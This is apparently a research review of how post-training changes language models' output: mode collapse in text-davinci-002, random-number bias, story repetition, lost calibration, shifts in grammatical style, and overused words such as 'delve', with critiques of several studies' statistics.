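This looks somewhat like a base model that keeps following an odd early word, but all 15 models were post-trained. Without base versions for comparison, the experiment can't show whether post-training caused the problem, reduced it or had no effect. InstructGPT was rewarded for each answer separately, and the next prompt was unrelated, so it had no direct incentive to wait for the user to explain more before answering. Laban and colleagues did not test whether this kind of training caused the problem. Their figures also date from May 2025 and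 come from simulated users and tasks with definite answers, not from creative writing.

### Long texts remain the gap

The most direct test would be to have people rate the coherence of long texts from the base and post-trained versions of the same model. A search found no such study from 2025 or 2026. Among the closest matches, Milička and colleagues compared base models with their tuned versions on style, not coherence. In the Olmo 3 comparison mentioned earlier, a judging model chose the better story overall, so coherence was again only one possible reason for the choice.

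*Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation* (2026) reports a blind comparison of human and GPT-2 text. It included no post-trained model, and the passages were only 120 to 190 tokens long. Judges preferred the human passage 47.5% of the time and the GPT-2 passage 32.5%, and called the rest ties. With just 20 pairs, that difference could be due to chance.

*LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) examines stories by current models but does not compare them with stories by the models' base versions. People and models wrote stories for the same sequences of film images. The human stories scored higher on a measure of narrative coherence and were harder for a language model to predict. Even if post-training makes stories more coherent, it has not yet raised them to the human level on this measure.

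## text-davinci-002: narrow answers and a mistaken diagnosis

Ratings of single answers can't reveal a lack of variety, because a stock reply looks fine until someone asks the same question again. *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a forum post by a researcher who writes as janus, drew attention to the problem by sampling two OpenAI models repeatedly. One was davinci, the original GPT-3 base model. The other was text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had post-trained to follow instructions. (Despite its name, it is not the base model davinci-002 that Milička and colleagues used.)

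### The number 97

One prompt asked for a random integer between 0 and 100 and began the reply with "Ok, the integer is", so that the next token had to be the number. If every number were equally likely, each would have a probability of about 1%. The base model came fairly close to that, slightly favouring 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. With other wordings, text-davinci-002's most likely number was usually 97, 33 or 42, and its probability ranged from 10% to 70%.

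People are bad at picking random numbers, so a good predictor of human text should also pick them somewhat unevenly. To rule out this explanation, janus tried prompts in which someone reports the roll of a fair die. The post-trained model favoured the highest number. It gave a fairly even spread only when the prompt imitated a Python session, where it did better than davinci. The same code inside a chat worked much worse. So the model could still spread its probability evenly, but rarely did so in the question-and-answer format used in its training.

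Open questions also produced narrow answers. Asked "are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 replied almost every time that there is no one answer to this question, often assigning each token a probability above 99%. It gave nearly the same reply when asked whether AIs are real. The model may have picked up this habit from training examples about controversial topics. janus also had it continue a story, in the clipped style of the forum 4chan, about a lawyer hired to represent a Google chatbot, and the lawyer kept walking out after a few lines. The training examples are unlikely to have included such stories, so janus concluded that the narrowness had spread beyond the kinds of text in those examples.

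### Why a higher temperature didn't help

If post-training had only sharpened the probabilities, a temperature above 1 should have restored the variety. At 1.4, the answers about bugs hardly changed. At 1.9, they followed the stock answer until the first nonsensical token, then became random words.

Suppose, for example, that the stock token has almost all the probability, ten sensible alternatives have 0.01% each, and 50,000 unsuitable tokens have a one-in-a-billion chance each.

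| Tokens | Temperature 1 | Temperature 1.4 | Temperature 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock token | 99.9% | 96.8% | 50.1% |
| Ten sensible alternatives | 0.1% | 1.3% | 3.9% |
| 50,000 unsuitable tokens | 0.005% | 1.8% | 46.0% |

Once the temperature is high enough that the stock token no longer dominates, nonsense tokens are together more than ten times as likely as the sensible alternatives. At temperature 1, top-p sampling at 95% would remove the nonsense, but it would also remove the sensible alternatives.

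Inserting text into a stock answer did not always change how it ended. In one test, janus added a sentence to the answer about bugs, saying that some people naively mistake shadows for substance, and let the model continue with greedy decoding. The model incorporated the sentence and then ended exactly as before, by saying that "it is up to the individual to decide". Other insertions did lead text-davinci-002 to say that bugs are probably real. janus called the recurring endings attractors and found none in the base model.

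A good prompt could sometimes avoid the problem. When another user asked the model to describe the shapes of letters, it recombined the same few rectangles and lines, as if it had no information about what letters look like. When the prompt included examples that described each letter in a different way, the model's descriptions were fairly accurate.

### The correction

The post was originally called "Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF". Later in November 2022, janus learned from several sources that OpenAI had not used RLHF on text-davinci-002, changed the title, and apologised for helping to spread the error. OpenAI then disclosed that it had fine-tuned the model on human-written answers and on model outputs that labellers had rated 7 out of 7. Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* likewise describes text-davinci-002 as trained this way and its successor, text-davinci-003,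 as trained with RLHF.

The mistake was easy to make because OpenAI used the name InstructGPT both for the RLHF models in its paper and for the models it sold. RLHF also seemed to explain the narrow answers, since pretraining rewards a model for spreading its probability as widely as the data warrants, while reinforcement learning tends to concentrate that probability on fewer outputs.

Fine-tuning on top-rated samples can concentrate it as well. If a model gives answer y with probability p(y), and labellers give that answer the top mark with probability a(y), the samples that pass the filter have the distribution

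$$p'(y)=\frac{p(y)\,a(y)}{\sum_{y'}p(y')\,a(y')}.$$

This has the same form as the RLHF optimum in the first section, with a(y) in place of exp(r/β). The three answers in that section had probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If A gets the top mark 60% of the time and the others each get it 20% of the time, their shares after filtering are 0.75, 0.15 and 0.10. If a model learns these shares and its samples are filtered the same way, A's share rises to 0.90. Springer, Advani and colleagues report in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* that SFT often makes answers more alike in meaning because the fine-tuning data is less varied than the pretraining text, and that the effect is stronger in larger models.

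RLHF may still have influenced text-davinci-002 indirectly. According to an OpenAI researcher, the rated samples came from a mix of previously trained models, with probably very few from base models. If some of those models had gone through RLHF, text-davinci-002 could have learned their tendencies by imitating their samples, but outsiders can't check this without the training data.

### Entropy across three models

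In March 2023, other researchers from Conjecture, the company where janus had done the work, compared the RLHF model text-davinci-003 with text-davinci-002 and with code-davinci-002, the base model of both. The original post had used the older davinci, but janus noted that the two base models usually gave similar random numbers. The RLHF model did not favour 97. Over four random-number prompts, the base model did not consistently have higher entropy than the other two, and on a fifth prompt it had the lowest. The fifth result is weak because text-davinci-002 mostly didn't answer that prompt with a number in the range. OpenAI's interface also showed only the most likely tokens, so the entropies were approximate.

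The walking lawyer example was no better as evidence. At a temperature of 0.3, the base model davinci had the lawyer leave in six of ten continuations and got stuck in repetition in three others. Even allowing for the low temperature, the ending evidently didn't depend on post-training.

Critics replied that the entropy of the next token is the wrong measure of how narrow a model's answers are. *Mysteries of mode collapse* contains a good counterexample, which janus had heard from Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher. OpenAI had once trained a model too hard on a reward for positive sentiment, and every story it wrote ended at a wedding party. Such a model may still vary its wording freely. Fifty sentences with two equally likely wordings each give 50 bits of entropy, even if every version ends with the same wedding. One critic also found that text-davinci-003 wrote a far narrower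 range of poetry than text-davinci-002 and kept producing cheerful verse. The researchers had tried to compare whole answers by meaning, but gave up when their software placed similar texts far apart.

*Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* supports this objection. It found, in a controlled series of models, that SFT and reward-based training affect the variety of next-token predictions differently from the variety of whole outputs. The three-model comparison shows that RLHF does not always make a model favour one number when asked for a random one, but it therefore provides little evidence about the variety of stories or poems.

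### Variety within a prompt and across prompts

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, measured whole outputs. They trained a 7B LLaMA model to summarise the Reddit posts from OpenAI's earlier project, first with SFT and then with RLHF, and drew 16 summaries for each of 500 posts at temperature 1. For a diversity measure D and summaries $y_{i1},\dots,y_{i16}$ of post i, they calculated

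$$D_{\text{within}}=\frac{1}{500}\sum_{i=1}^{500}D(y_{i1},\dots,y_{i16}),\qquad D_{\text{across}}=D(y_{11},y_{21},\dots,y_{500,1}).$$

The first is low when a model summarises the same post the same way each time, and the second is low when its summaries of different posts resemble one another, as with the wedding parties.

Within a post, the RLHF model's summaries were much less varied than the SFT model's, in both word sequences and meaning. Across posts, they were only slightly less varied. A third measure, which counts how often sentences contradict or imply each other, showed no meaningful difference. Early tests on answers to general instructions found no clear difference either, perhaps because the measures suit short texts. The comparison didn't include a base model, so it can't show how much variety SFT had already removed.

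Kirk and colleagues also used the reward model to pick the best of 16 summaries by the SFT model. Across posts, the selected summaries were at least as varied in wording and meaning as ordinary SFT summaries, so the reward model's preferences alone do not explain the RLHF model's loss of variety. A stronger KL penalty lowered both quality and variety within a post. This is odd, because the formula for the RLHF optimum implies that a very strong penalty should recover the SFT model. Training presumably stopped well short of the optimum.

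### Stories by many narrators, and by one

A model with a settled voice might also fail to take on other voices when asked. Hamilton (2024) tested this in *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration* by asking three OpenAI models for stories by different kinds of narrator. The prompts varied the narrator's education, ethnicity, gender and sexual orientation, along with the audience, the type of story and the phrasing of the request. Each model wrote 1,458 stories to cover every combination, for a total of 4,374.

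Hamilton then used a program that groups texts by shared vocabulary. Most stories by the two older models didn't fit into any clear group. Those by gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind the free ChatGPT, formed many distinct groups, such as one about a man called Kofi, a village and a tree. Names like Amara and Rachel recurred regardless of who was supposed to be telling the story.

Hamilton suspected that too much alignment training had made the newer model repetitive. But the older, more varied models included text-davinci-003, which had been through RLHF, so RLHF alone doesn't explain the difference. The comparison didn't include a base model either, and the evidence is a chart and a reading of the stories.

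In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) measured the habit in newer models. They sent five versions of "write a story" 1,000 times each to small models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI. Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3% contained at least one of the same 11 words. A lighthouse appeared in 51% and the name Elias in 26.5%. Elias was about 900 times as frequent as in a collection of 2,700 recent novels.

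Olmo 3's training data is public, so Hamilton and Mimno could look for the source. Fewer than 4% of the 78,958 stories in its post-training data contained any of the 11 words. A model that matched those proportions would not put a lighthouse in half its stories, so training must have amplified a small minority of the examples. Hamilton and Mimno suspect that models learn to avoid the copyrighted characters and adult content in many of the other stories, but they have not tested this.

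### One base model, several recipes

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compares the 8B and 70B base models of Llama 3.1 with four post-trained versions of each, a kind of comparison that was not possible with text-davinci-002. One version is Meta's Instruct model. The other three come from the Tülu 3 recipe: one after SFT, one after SFT and DPO, and one after the complete recipe, which adds reinforcement learning.

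Asked for a random integer from 0 to 10, the base models were much closer to an even spread over 1,500 answers. All the post-trained versions favoured 7, and Meta's gave it most of the time. West and Potts measured the unevenness with

$$\chi^2=\sum_{k=0}^{10}\frac{(O_k-E)^2}{E},$$

where O_k is how often the number k came up and E is how often it would come up in a perfectly even spread. The post-trained models scored roughly ten times as high as their base models or worse. Raising the temperature until their entropy matched the base model's didn't fix this in the 8B models, because much of the extra probability went to tokens that weren't valid answers. The 70B models were more uneven than the 8B ones, with or without post-training.

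The base models' most frequent answer was also 7, so post-training seems to have strengthened an existing tendency here. This explanation does not apply to text-davinci-002, whose ranking of numbers was unrelated to davinci's. The RLHF formula also would not predict the strengthening if all numbers earned the same reward. One possible cause is raters' preference for familiar text, discussed in a later section.

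The next table covers sequences of ten numbers and two games. A lower χ² means more even counts. Each game score is the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost.

| Model | Sequences, χ² (8B / 70B) | Rock paper scissors (8B / 70B) | Hide and seek (8B / 70B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 13.9 / 29.2 | −21.6 / −15.0 | 33.8 / 51.0 |
| Tülu, SFT | 52.3 / 21.8 | −25.4 / −21.3 | −18.2 / 6.2 |
| Tülu, DPO | 100.8 / 22.9 | −34.9 / −34.0 | −50.0 / −30.2 |
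| Tülu, complete | 129.1 / 18.3 | −40.1 / −33.6 | −55.2 / −33.6 |
| Llama Instruct | 115.1 / 43.6 | −36.9 / −50.1 | −13.0 / −38.0 |

At 70B, all three Tülu versions spread their choices across the numbers more evenly than the base model did, partly by avoiding repeats, as people do. A fair process produces ten different numbers only about 1 time in 650, and most often produces three repeats. The base models also most often produced three repeats, whereas every post-trained model most often produced none.

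In the games, the opponent was a program that had access to the model's probabilities and countered its most likely move. If a model plays rock 50% of the time, the program plays paper and wins half the time. A perfectly random player would score 0 at rock paper scissors and about 71 at hide and seek. The base models fell well short of these scores but did better than every post-trained version. In rock paper scissors, the base models' most likely move usually had a probability of around 50%, while the 70B Instruct model became almost fully predictable in some rounds. Post-trained models were also more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss.

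The SFT version was usually the closest to the base model, which suggests that the later stages caused much of the gap in this recipe. A later section covers Karouzos and colleagues' stage-by-stage results for Olmo 3. The base models' prompts lacked the chat format and were sometimes worded slightly differently, which could explain some of the gap.

### Poems that nobody disliked

For a less artificial test, West and Potts had the 70B base model and two post-trained models, Llama Instruct and the complete Tülu, write four-line poems about coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones. For each topic, people compared pairs drawn from five poems by each model. In 720 comparisons, split into separate groups by question, they judged which poem was more original, which was more pleasant or which they preferred.

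The base model wrote the most original poem on all four topics. If the three models had been equally good, this would happen by chance about once in 81 tries. It never wrote the most pleasant poem, and its poem was the overall favorite on only one topic. Its typical poem ranked between tenth and eleventh of 15 for preference, the lowest of the three models. Preference correlated weakly with pleasantness (rank correlation 0.34) and not at all with originality (−0.08).

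The difference is easy to see in the poems. The base model's winning coffee poem is about adenosine and neurotransmitters. Three of the Instruct model's five coffee poems open with "Rich aroma fills the air" and the other two with "Steaming cup, aromatic delight". All five of its sleep poems begin with "Softly". Each is pleasant enough on its own, and a rater who sees a single pair has no reason to mark a poem down for resembling the rest. *Generative AI mode collapse* gives this as one reason developers tolerate the problem, since the usual answer gets better and the loss shows only across many outputs.

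### Confidence and accuracy

Post-training similarly made GPT-4 less well calibrated. A model is calibrated if, for example, the answers to which it assigns a 70% probability are right 70% of the time. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) checked this on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, using the probabilities the model assigned internally to options A to D rather than percentages it wrote in its answers. These probabilities closely matched the share of correct answers before post-training, but the match was considerably worse afterwards.

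Pretraining favours calibration because of how it scores predictions. If an option is right in a fraction q of cases and the model gives it probability p, the average error is

$$-q\log p-(1-q)\log(1-p),$$

which is lowest at p = q. A reward for correct answers has a different optimum. Suppose a calibrated model gives option B 70% and the other three 10% each. If it samples from these probabilities, it is right 0.7² + 3 × 0.1² = 52% of the time. If it always answers B, it is right 70% of the time, so the reward pushes its confidence in B towards 100% while the accuracy stays at 70%. OpenAI did not identify the cause of GPT-4's loss, and its reward model judged more than correctness, but the same pressure would apply wherever raters prefer the right answer.

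Users arguably want this for factual questions. When someone asks whether a claim is true, answering "probably" every time is more useful than answering "yes" in 80% of conversations and "no" in the rest.

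## Llama 3: grammar before and after instruction tuning

Post-training also changes how often a model uses ordinary grammatical constructions. These changes are harder to notice than stock phrases such as "Rich aroma fills the air", and readers may sense them without being able to say what is different. Reinhart, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, measured them by having base and post-trained versions of Meta's Llama 3 continue the same human texts.

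### Biber's features

The method comes from the linguist Douglas Biber, who in 1988 described the style of texts by counting 67 features of their words and grammar. Reinhart and colleagues counted 66 of these, as rates per 1,000 words. Three of them matter most here:

- A present participial clause adds a second action with an -ing verb. GPT-4o's sentence "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring, evading Show's heavy blows" has two.
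- A nominalization is a noun built from a verb or an adjective. "The destruction of the forest led to a reduction in rainfall" has two, "destruction" and "reduction". The manual for the counting software, *Package {pseudobibeR}*, lists the endings -tion, -ment, -ness and -ity.
- An agentless passive leaves out who did something, as in "The model was fitted".

Many features rise and fall together. Conversation is full of contractions, "you" and verbs like "think", while reports have long words and many nouns. Biber's multidimensional analysis uses a statistical technique called factor analysis to find such groups, and it reduced the 67 features to six dimensions. A text's score on dimension k is

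$$D_k=\sum_j w_{kj}\,\frac{x_j-\mu_j}{\sigma_j},$$

where x_j is the rate of feature j in the text, μ_j and σ_j are its average and standard deviation in a reference collection, and w_kj is the feature's weight. The first dimension runs from involved language, such as a chat between friends, to informational language. Suppose contractions have a weight of 1 on it and nouns a weight of −1. A text whose contractions are one standard deviation above average and whose nouns are one below then scores 2, well towards the involved end.

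### One text, six continuations

Reinhart and colleagues collected 12,000 English texts from academic articles, news, fiction, podcast transcripts, blogs, and film and television scripts. They split roughly the first 1,000 words of each text in half and gave the first half to six models. Each model wrote about 500 more words, which the researchers compared with the author's second half. The models were the base and Instruct versions of Meta's Llama 3 8B and 70B, plus GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini. As a check, the researchers used a second collection of 12,000 texts from a standard corpus of American English.

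The next table gives some of the human rates, and each model's rate as a multiple of the human one.

| Feature | Human, per 1,000 words | Llama 70B base | Llama 70B Instruct | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present participial clauses | 1.7 | 1.02 | 2.61 | 5.27 |
| Nominalizations | 14.6 | 0.91 | 1.51 | 2.14 |
| Paired words ("nouns and verbs") | 6.1 | 0.97 | 1.70 | 1.94 |
| "Because" | 1.5 | 1.05 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
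| Agentless passives | 7.8 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Adjectives before a noun | 43.8 | 0.83 | 1.04 | 1.50 |
| Contractions | 18.1 | 1.29 | 1.39 | 0.60 |

GPT-4o used participial clauses at 5.3 times the human rate and nominalizations at 2.1 times. A 500-word passage would have four or five participial clauses, where a person would typically write one. Reinhart and colleagues call the result a dense, noun-heavy style. The Instruct versions of Llama also used both features more often than people did, while the base versions stayed close to the human rates. The larger Llama models were not clearly closer to human writing than the smaller ones.

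Based on the published rates for all 66 features, the 70B Instruct model differed from the human rate by more than a factor of two on eight features, and the 70B base model did so on only one, split infinitives. But the base model was further from the human rate on about a third of the features, including adjectives before a noun.

Average rates can also hide failures in individual texts. The 8B base model used the name Deborah at 52 times the human rate, mostly because one of its texts repeated the name 308 times. Holtzman and colleagues found the same kind of loop in GPT-2. The researchers also discarded every text for which any of the six models refused, wrote nonsense or produced fewer than 100 words. That left 8,290 of the 12,000, so some of the base models' worst failures may be missing from the comparison.

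### Guessing who wrote a passage

Reinhart and colleagues then trained programs, including a random forest, to identify a text's source from its grammar alone. A random forest combines the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree predicts a source by checking a series of conditions on the counts, such as whether a text has more than four participial clauses per 1,000 words. The forest was right 66% of the time on texts it had not seen, compared with 14% for guessing among the seven possible sources (the human author and the six models). Most of its errors confused two sizes of the same kind of model, such as the 8B and 70B Instruct models, and it mistook only 4.2% of the models' texts for human ones.

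Telling one model's text from human text is an easier task, in which guessing gives 50% accuracy. A simple classifier using a weighted sum of the features reached about 75% for the Llama base models, 90% to 93% for the Instruct models and 95% to 97% for the GPT-4o models, so it found the base models much harder to tell from people.

However, the random forest identified the base models about 93% of the time, nearly as often as it identified the Instruct models. Unlike the simple classifier, it can use combinations of features and can treat both unusually high and unusually low values of a feature as evidence. The base models' text therefore differs from human text in ways that its near-human averages don't show. Loops may be part of the reason, since a looping passage has far too much of some features and almost none of others.

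The researchers also tested the forests on abstracts of scientific papers, half of them written by GPT-3.5, whose text was not in any forest's training data. The forests trained to recognise Llama base models did no better than chance, but those trained on post-trained models classified 58% to 71% of the abstracts correctly. This suggests that post-trained models from different companies share some grammatical patterns.

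### What the comparison can and cannot isolate

A base model and its Instruct version have the same pretraining, so pretraining alone cannot explain the differences between them. Reinhart and colleagues attribute the differences to instruction tuning, which here means all of Meta's post-training, including training on human feedback. The experiment therefore can't show which stage of post-training caused them.

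The prompts also differed. The base models received only the text, while the post-trained models were also told to continue it in the same style, tone and diction for exactly 500 words. One visible effect was that the Instruct models overused the word "continuation", because they began some answers by announcing a continuation.

GPT-4o cannot be compared with its base version, because OpenAI has not released it. GPT-4o shares some habits with Llama Instruct, and tuning plausibly caused them. GPT-4o also used agentless passives at about half the human rate, but tuning hardly changed Llama's rate. GPT-4o's low rate could come from OpenAI's post-training, the model's pretraining data or both.

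In *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026) object that continuing a long human text mainly tests pretraining, because the prompt already contains the patterns to copy. They instead described a situation, such as a conversation between particular people, and let the model work out the appropriate language. All seven post-trained models they tested differed from human writers in all five registers, and the larger models were not consistently closer. They left out base models, which tend not to follow such instructions, so their method can't measure the effect of post-training.

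A compromise is to give the model only a title. Rallapalli, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Stylistic Variation in Human and LLM Writing*, analysed 467,985 texts by people and 11 mostly older models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, including three base models with chat versions. A chat model might be told to write the abstract of a paper with a given title, while a base model got an opening line introducing that abstract. Neither prompt included any of the original text or asked the model to imitate people. The models again overused nominalizations and similar features, and the chat versions did so more than the base versions. Genre had a larger effect than the source, so a model's news story resembled a human news story more than the same model's poem.

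A similar shift appears when people use models to write. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that essays written with language models had 50% fewer pronouns, 14% more nouns and 33% more adjectives than essays people wrote on their own. Even when the models made only minimal edits, pronouns fell by 31% to 56%.

Reinhart's annotated reading list, *llm style*, describes two experiments that are relevant to the cause. Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) fine-tuned models on tweets, which greatly reduced the grammatical differences between the models' tweets and human ones. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model with a penalty on long answers, and it became more likely to use some of the denser constructions. So further training can move a model's grammar towards human writing or away from it, depending on the examples and the reward.

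### Recognising a model by its answers

The classifiers above mostly separate models from people. A classifier's accuracy at telling models apart is a more direct measure of idiosyncrasy, because it would be no better than chance if all models wrote alike. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, collected 11,000 texts from each of several models. They fine-tuned a neural network to identify which model wrote each text, training it on 10,000 texts per model and testing it on the rest.

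The network was right 97.1% of the time for five assistants (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3), where guessing would give 20%. It was right 96.3% of the time for four smaller post-trained models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, and 87.3% for their base versions, where guessing would give 25% in each case. Base models therefore have recognisable habits too. The 96.3% and 87.3% figures aren't strictly comparable, because the post-trained models answered chat prompts while the base models continued web pages.

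Sun and colleagues then altered the texts and trained new classifiers to see what information remained. This table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Text given to the classifier | Five assistants | Four post-trained models | Their base versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.1 | 96.3 | 87.3 |
| Without punctuation and layout | 95.1 | 93.8 | 75.4 |
| The same, with words shuffled | 88.9 | 88.9 | 68.3 |
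| Layout only, without the words | 73.1 | 77.7 | 38.5 |
| Paraphrased | 91.4 | 92.2 | 71.7 |
| Translated into Chinese | 91.8 | 92.7 | 74.0 |
| Summarised | 58.1 | 57.5 | 44.7 |

Much of a model's recognisable style lies in which words it uses, since the classifier still did well after shuffling destroyed the grammar. But accuracy for the post-trained models also stayed above 90% after GPT-4o mini paraphrased or translated the text, replacing many or all of the original words, so the models must also differ in the content they include. Layout is far more useful for identifying post-trained models than base models, which mostly write plain text.

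The base models' writing patterns seem subtler. BERT, an older and weaker network, reached 91.5% accuracy on the post-trained models but only 66.0% on the base ones. Reinhart and colleagues' simple classifier was similarly less accurate on the Llama base models.

The best evidence about causes comes from two experiments in which Sun and colleagues fine-tuned base models themselves. In the first, they trained Llama and Gemma on the same ChatGPT-generated dialogues, which reduced the classifier's accuracy at telling the two apart from 96.5% to 59.8%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. In the second, they trained one copy of a Qwen base model on answers from Llama's post-trained version and another copy on answers from Gemma's. The classifier could tell these copies apart 98.9% of the time. In these experiments at least, the SFT data affected a model's recognisable style more than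 the base model did.

### Sixteen models in English and Czech

Milička and colleagues used Biber's dimensions to compare 16 models with the human authors whose texts the models continued. Human authors' style also varies within a text. The second halves of the English texts scored on average 1.5 points lower than the first halves on the first dimension, meaning they were more informational. The benchmark therefore divides a model's average shift on each dimension by the standard error of the difference between the human halves, then combines the six results into one distance.

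Llama 3.1 405B Base had the smallest distance from human writing in English, which agrees with Reinhart and colleagues. Most models shifted towards informational language, which fits the extra nouns. They also tended to state explicitly what they were referring to, while human authors relied more on the reader knowing the situation. The old base model davinci-002 did well on that dimension, but most other models failed. Llama's Instruct version matched many texts reasonably well but failed completely on some, where its outputs all had similar scores regardless of the original text.

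Prompts also had a large effect. When given the long instructions that OpenAI used for ChatGPT, GPT-3.5 wrote more like newer GPT-4 models than like itself with a short prompt. Some of the difference between a base model and an assistant may therefore come from the assistant's instructions.

In Czech, the best model's distance was about 40, which even the worst models in English barely exceeded, though the two scales aren't strictly comparable because a standard error depends on the number of texts. The closest to a working base model in Czech was GPT-3.5 in a mode that simply continues text, but it had been through RLHF, and its overall distance was similar to the chat version's. The evidence that base models imitate human style better is therefore limited to English.

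### Why "no significant difference" doesn't mean no difference

Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, reaches the opposite conclusion, that post-training neither causes nor worsens the typical style of AI text. The study counted 24 features, including headings, bullet points, semicolons and stock phrases, in 1,000 outputs per model. It divided each feature's rate by its rate in a large sample of pretraining text and averaged the 24 ratios. An average of 1 would be typical of a model that uses every feature as often as the sample does. These are the four pairs of base and post-trained models:

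| Pair | Base | Post-trained | Change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 8.08 | 104.60 | +1,194% | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.97 | 10.87 | +174% | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.39 | 10.64 | −14% | 0.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.94 | 6.98 | +138% | 0.46 |

Three of the four averages more than doubled, and one rose thirteenfold. Mahapatra treats the p-values as evidence that post-training has no effect, but they can't show that. A p-value of 0.26 means that if post-training made no difference, a gap at least this large would turn up 26% of the time. A high p-value can mean that the effect is small or that the measurement is too noisy to detect a large one.

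In this study the measurement is very noisy. OLMo's post-trained version used headings at about 2,097 times the reference rate, and this one feature accounts for 84% of its average. Mahapatra doesn't name the statistical test, but a t-test, which is a common choice, shows the problem. It divides the average change by its standard error:

$$t=\frac{\bar d}{s/\sqrt{n}}.$$

If one of the 24 features rises by x and the others don't change, the average change is x/24. The standard deviation is x/√24, so the standard error is also x/24, and t is exactly 1 however large x is. The p-value is then about 0.33, so this test would find no significant difference even if a model used far more headings, as long as the other features stayed the same.

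Treating each pair as a single observation doesn't help, because there are only four pairs. If post-training had no effect, each pair would be equally likely to rise or fall, and all four would move in the same direction with a probability of 2 × (1/2)⁴, or 12.5%. A test that uses only the direction of change therefore can't reach the usual 5% threshold.

Across the four results, post-training multiplied the score by 2.9 on average (geometric mean), with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.5 to 17. The results are therefore compatible with a halving, no effect or a seventeenfold increase. A claim of no effect would need the whole interval to lie close to 1, which would take more pairs and a measure that one feature can't dominate.

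The comparison has other weaknesses. The Mistral base model is version 0.3, but the Instruct model is version 0.2. The 1,000 outputs per model came from only 15 prompts, all for essays on subjects such as remote work and climate change.

Mahapatra makes a good point about these prompts. The base models' averages were also far above 1, probably in part because essays contain more headings, lists and formal phrases than the mixture of web pages, books and code in the reference sample. Comparing a chatbot's essays with average web text would therefore exaggerate the effect of post-training. Reinhart and colleagues avoided this by comparing each model's continuation with the author's own.

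## "Delve" and the goblins: how training installs favourite words

Chatbots also overuse certain words. "Delve" is the most famous, and others turn up mostly in fiction. *Antislop* (2025) compared 67 models with human writing, and "flickered" was among the 120 most overused words for 66 of them.

In *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) define a verbal tic as a recurring expression that has little to do with what the text needs at that point. A word can therefore be frequent without being a tic, as "glacier" is in an article on glaciers. They also found few comparable measurements of the newest models, and most of the controlled evidence still comes from older or smaller ones.

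### Looking for the source of "delve"

*Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (Juzek and Ward, 2024) lists 21 overused words, including "delves", "underscores" and "surpasses". Each became more common in biomedical abstracts between 2020 and 2024 for no obvious reason (unlike "omicron", which also rose sharply). When ChatGPT-3.5 wrote abstracts for the same papers, it also used each word more than the human authors had.

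ChatGPT used these words far more often than scientific abstracts, news or Wikipedia do, which suggests that it wasn't simply copying its training data. There was also no support in a collection of regional varieties of English for the theory that the words came from the English of the people who rate answers, for example in Nigeria, although the collection holds only about a million words for most varieties.

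A comparison of two Llama 2 models suggested that post-training plays a role. The base model's predictions were about equally uncertain on human abstracts and on ChatGPT's (entropy of 1.62 and 1.63). The chat model's predictions were more certain on ChatGPT's abstracts (0.89) than on human ones (1.05). Any feature of ChatGPT's prose could have caused that difference, so the result is weak evidence about particular words.

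### The same abstracts, before and after

Juzek and Ward (2025) ran a more direct test in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*. They had the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.2 3B continue the first half of each of 9,853 biomedical abstracts from 2020. GPT-4o then removed loops and chatty remarks, which left 2.3 million words from the base model and 2.2 million from the Instruct model. The table gives the rates of some words that the Instruct model used more often.

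| Word | Base, per million words | Instruct, per million words |
|---|---|---|
| nuanced | 0.6 | 51.4 |
| underscore (verb) | 4.3 | 124.9 |
| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 |
| generalizability | 2.4 | 78.5 |
| reliance | 1.2 | 40.1 |
| radar | 0.6 | 16.4 |

"Nuanced" became more than 80 times as frequent. The increase is clear, but the exact multiple is unreliable because the starting rate of 0.6 per million is only one or two occurrences in a collection of this size. The list mixes favourite words with words that became more frequent because the Instruct model kept to the subject while the base model did not. "Radar" is one of the latter, since several of the abstracts were about radar.

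The Instruct model used 814 words significantly more than the base model did, and it used 813 of these significantly more than the human authors did in their own second halves. For those 813 words, post-training moved the model away from human usage.

### What raters prefer

If raters slightly prefer texts with such words, preference training could be the cause. In their earlier study, Juzek and Ward tested this with an online experiment, but the result was inconclusive, partly because participants seemed wary of abstracts that opened with "delve".

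For the new experiment, they had Llama Instruct write 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts from keywords. They discarded any version that was too long or too short, or that contained one of the 21 notorious words. They scored each remaining version by how many of the Instruct model's favourite words it contained, giving more weight to words with larger increases. The final test used 30 pairs, each with a high-scoring and a low-scoring version of the same abstract. The two versions were about the same length, averaging 105 and 104 words.

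AI companies often hire raters in poorer countries, so the researchers recruited 400 people from countries such as Kenya, Nigeria and the Philippines. Nearly half failed the attention checks, rated too few pairs or answered too fast. The remaining 213 gave 4,039 ratings and chose the version with more of the favourite words 52.4% of the time.

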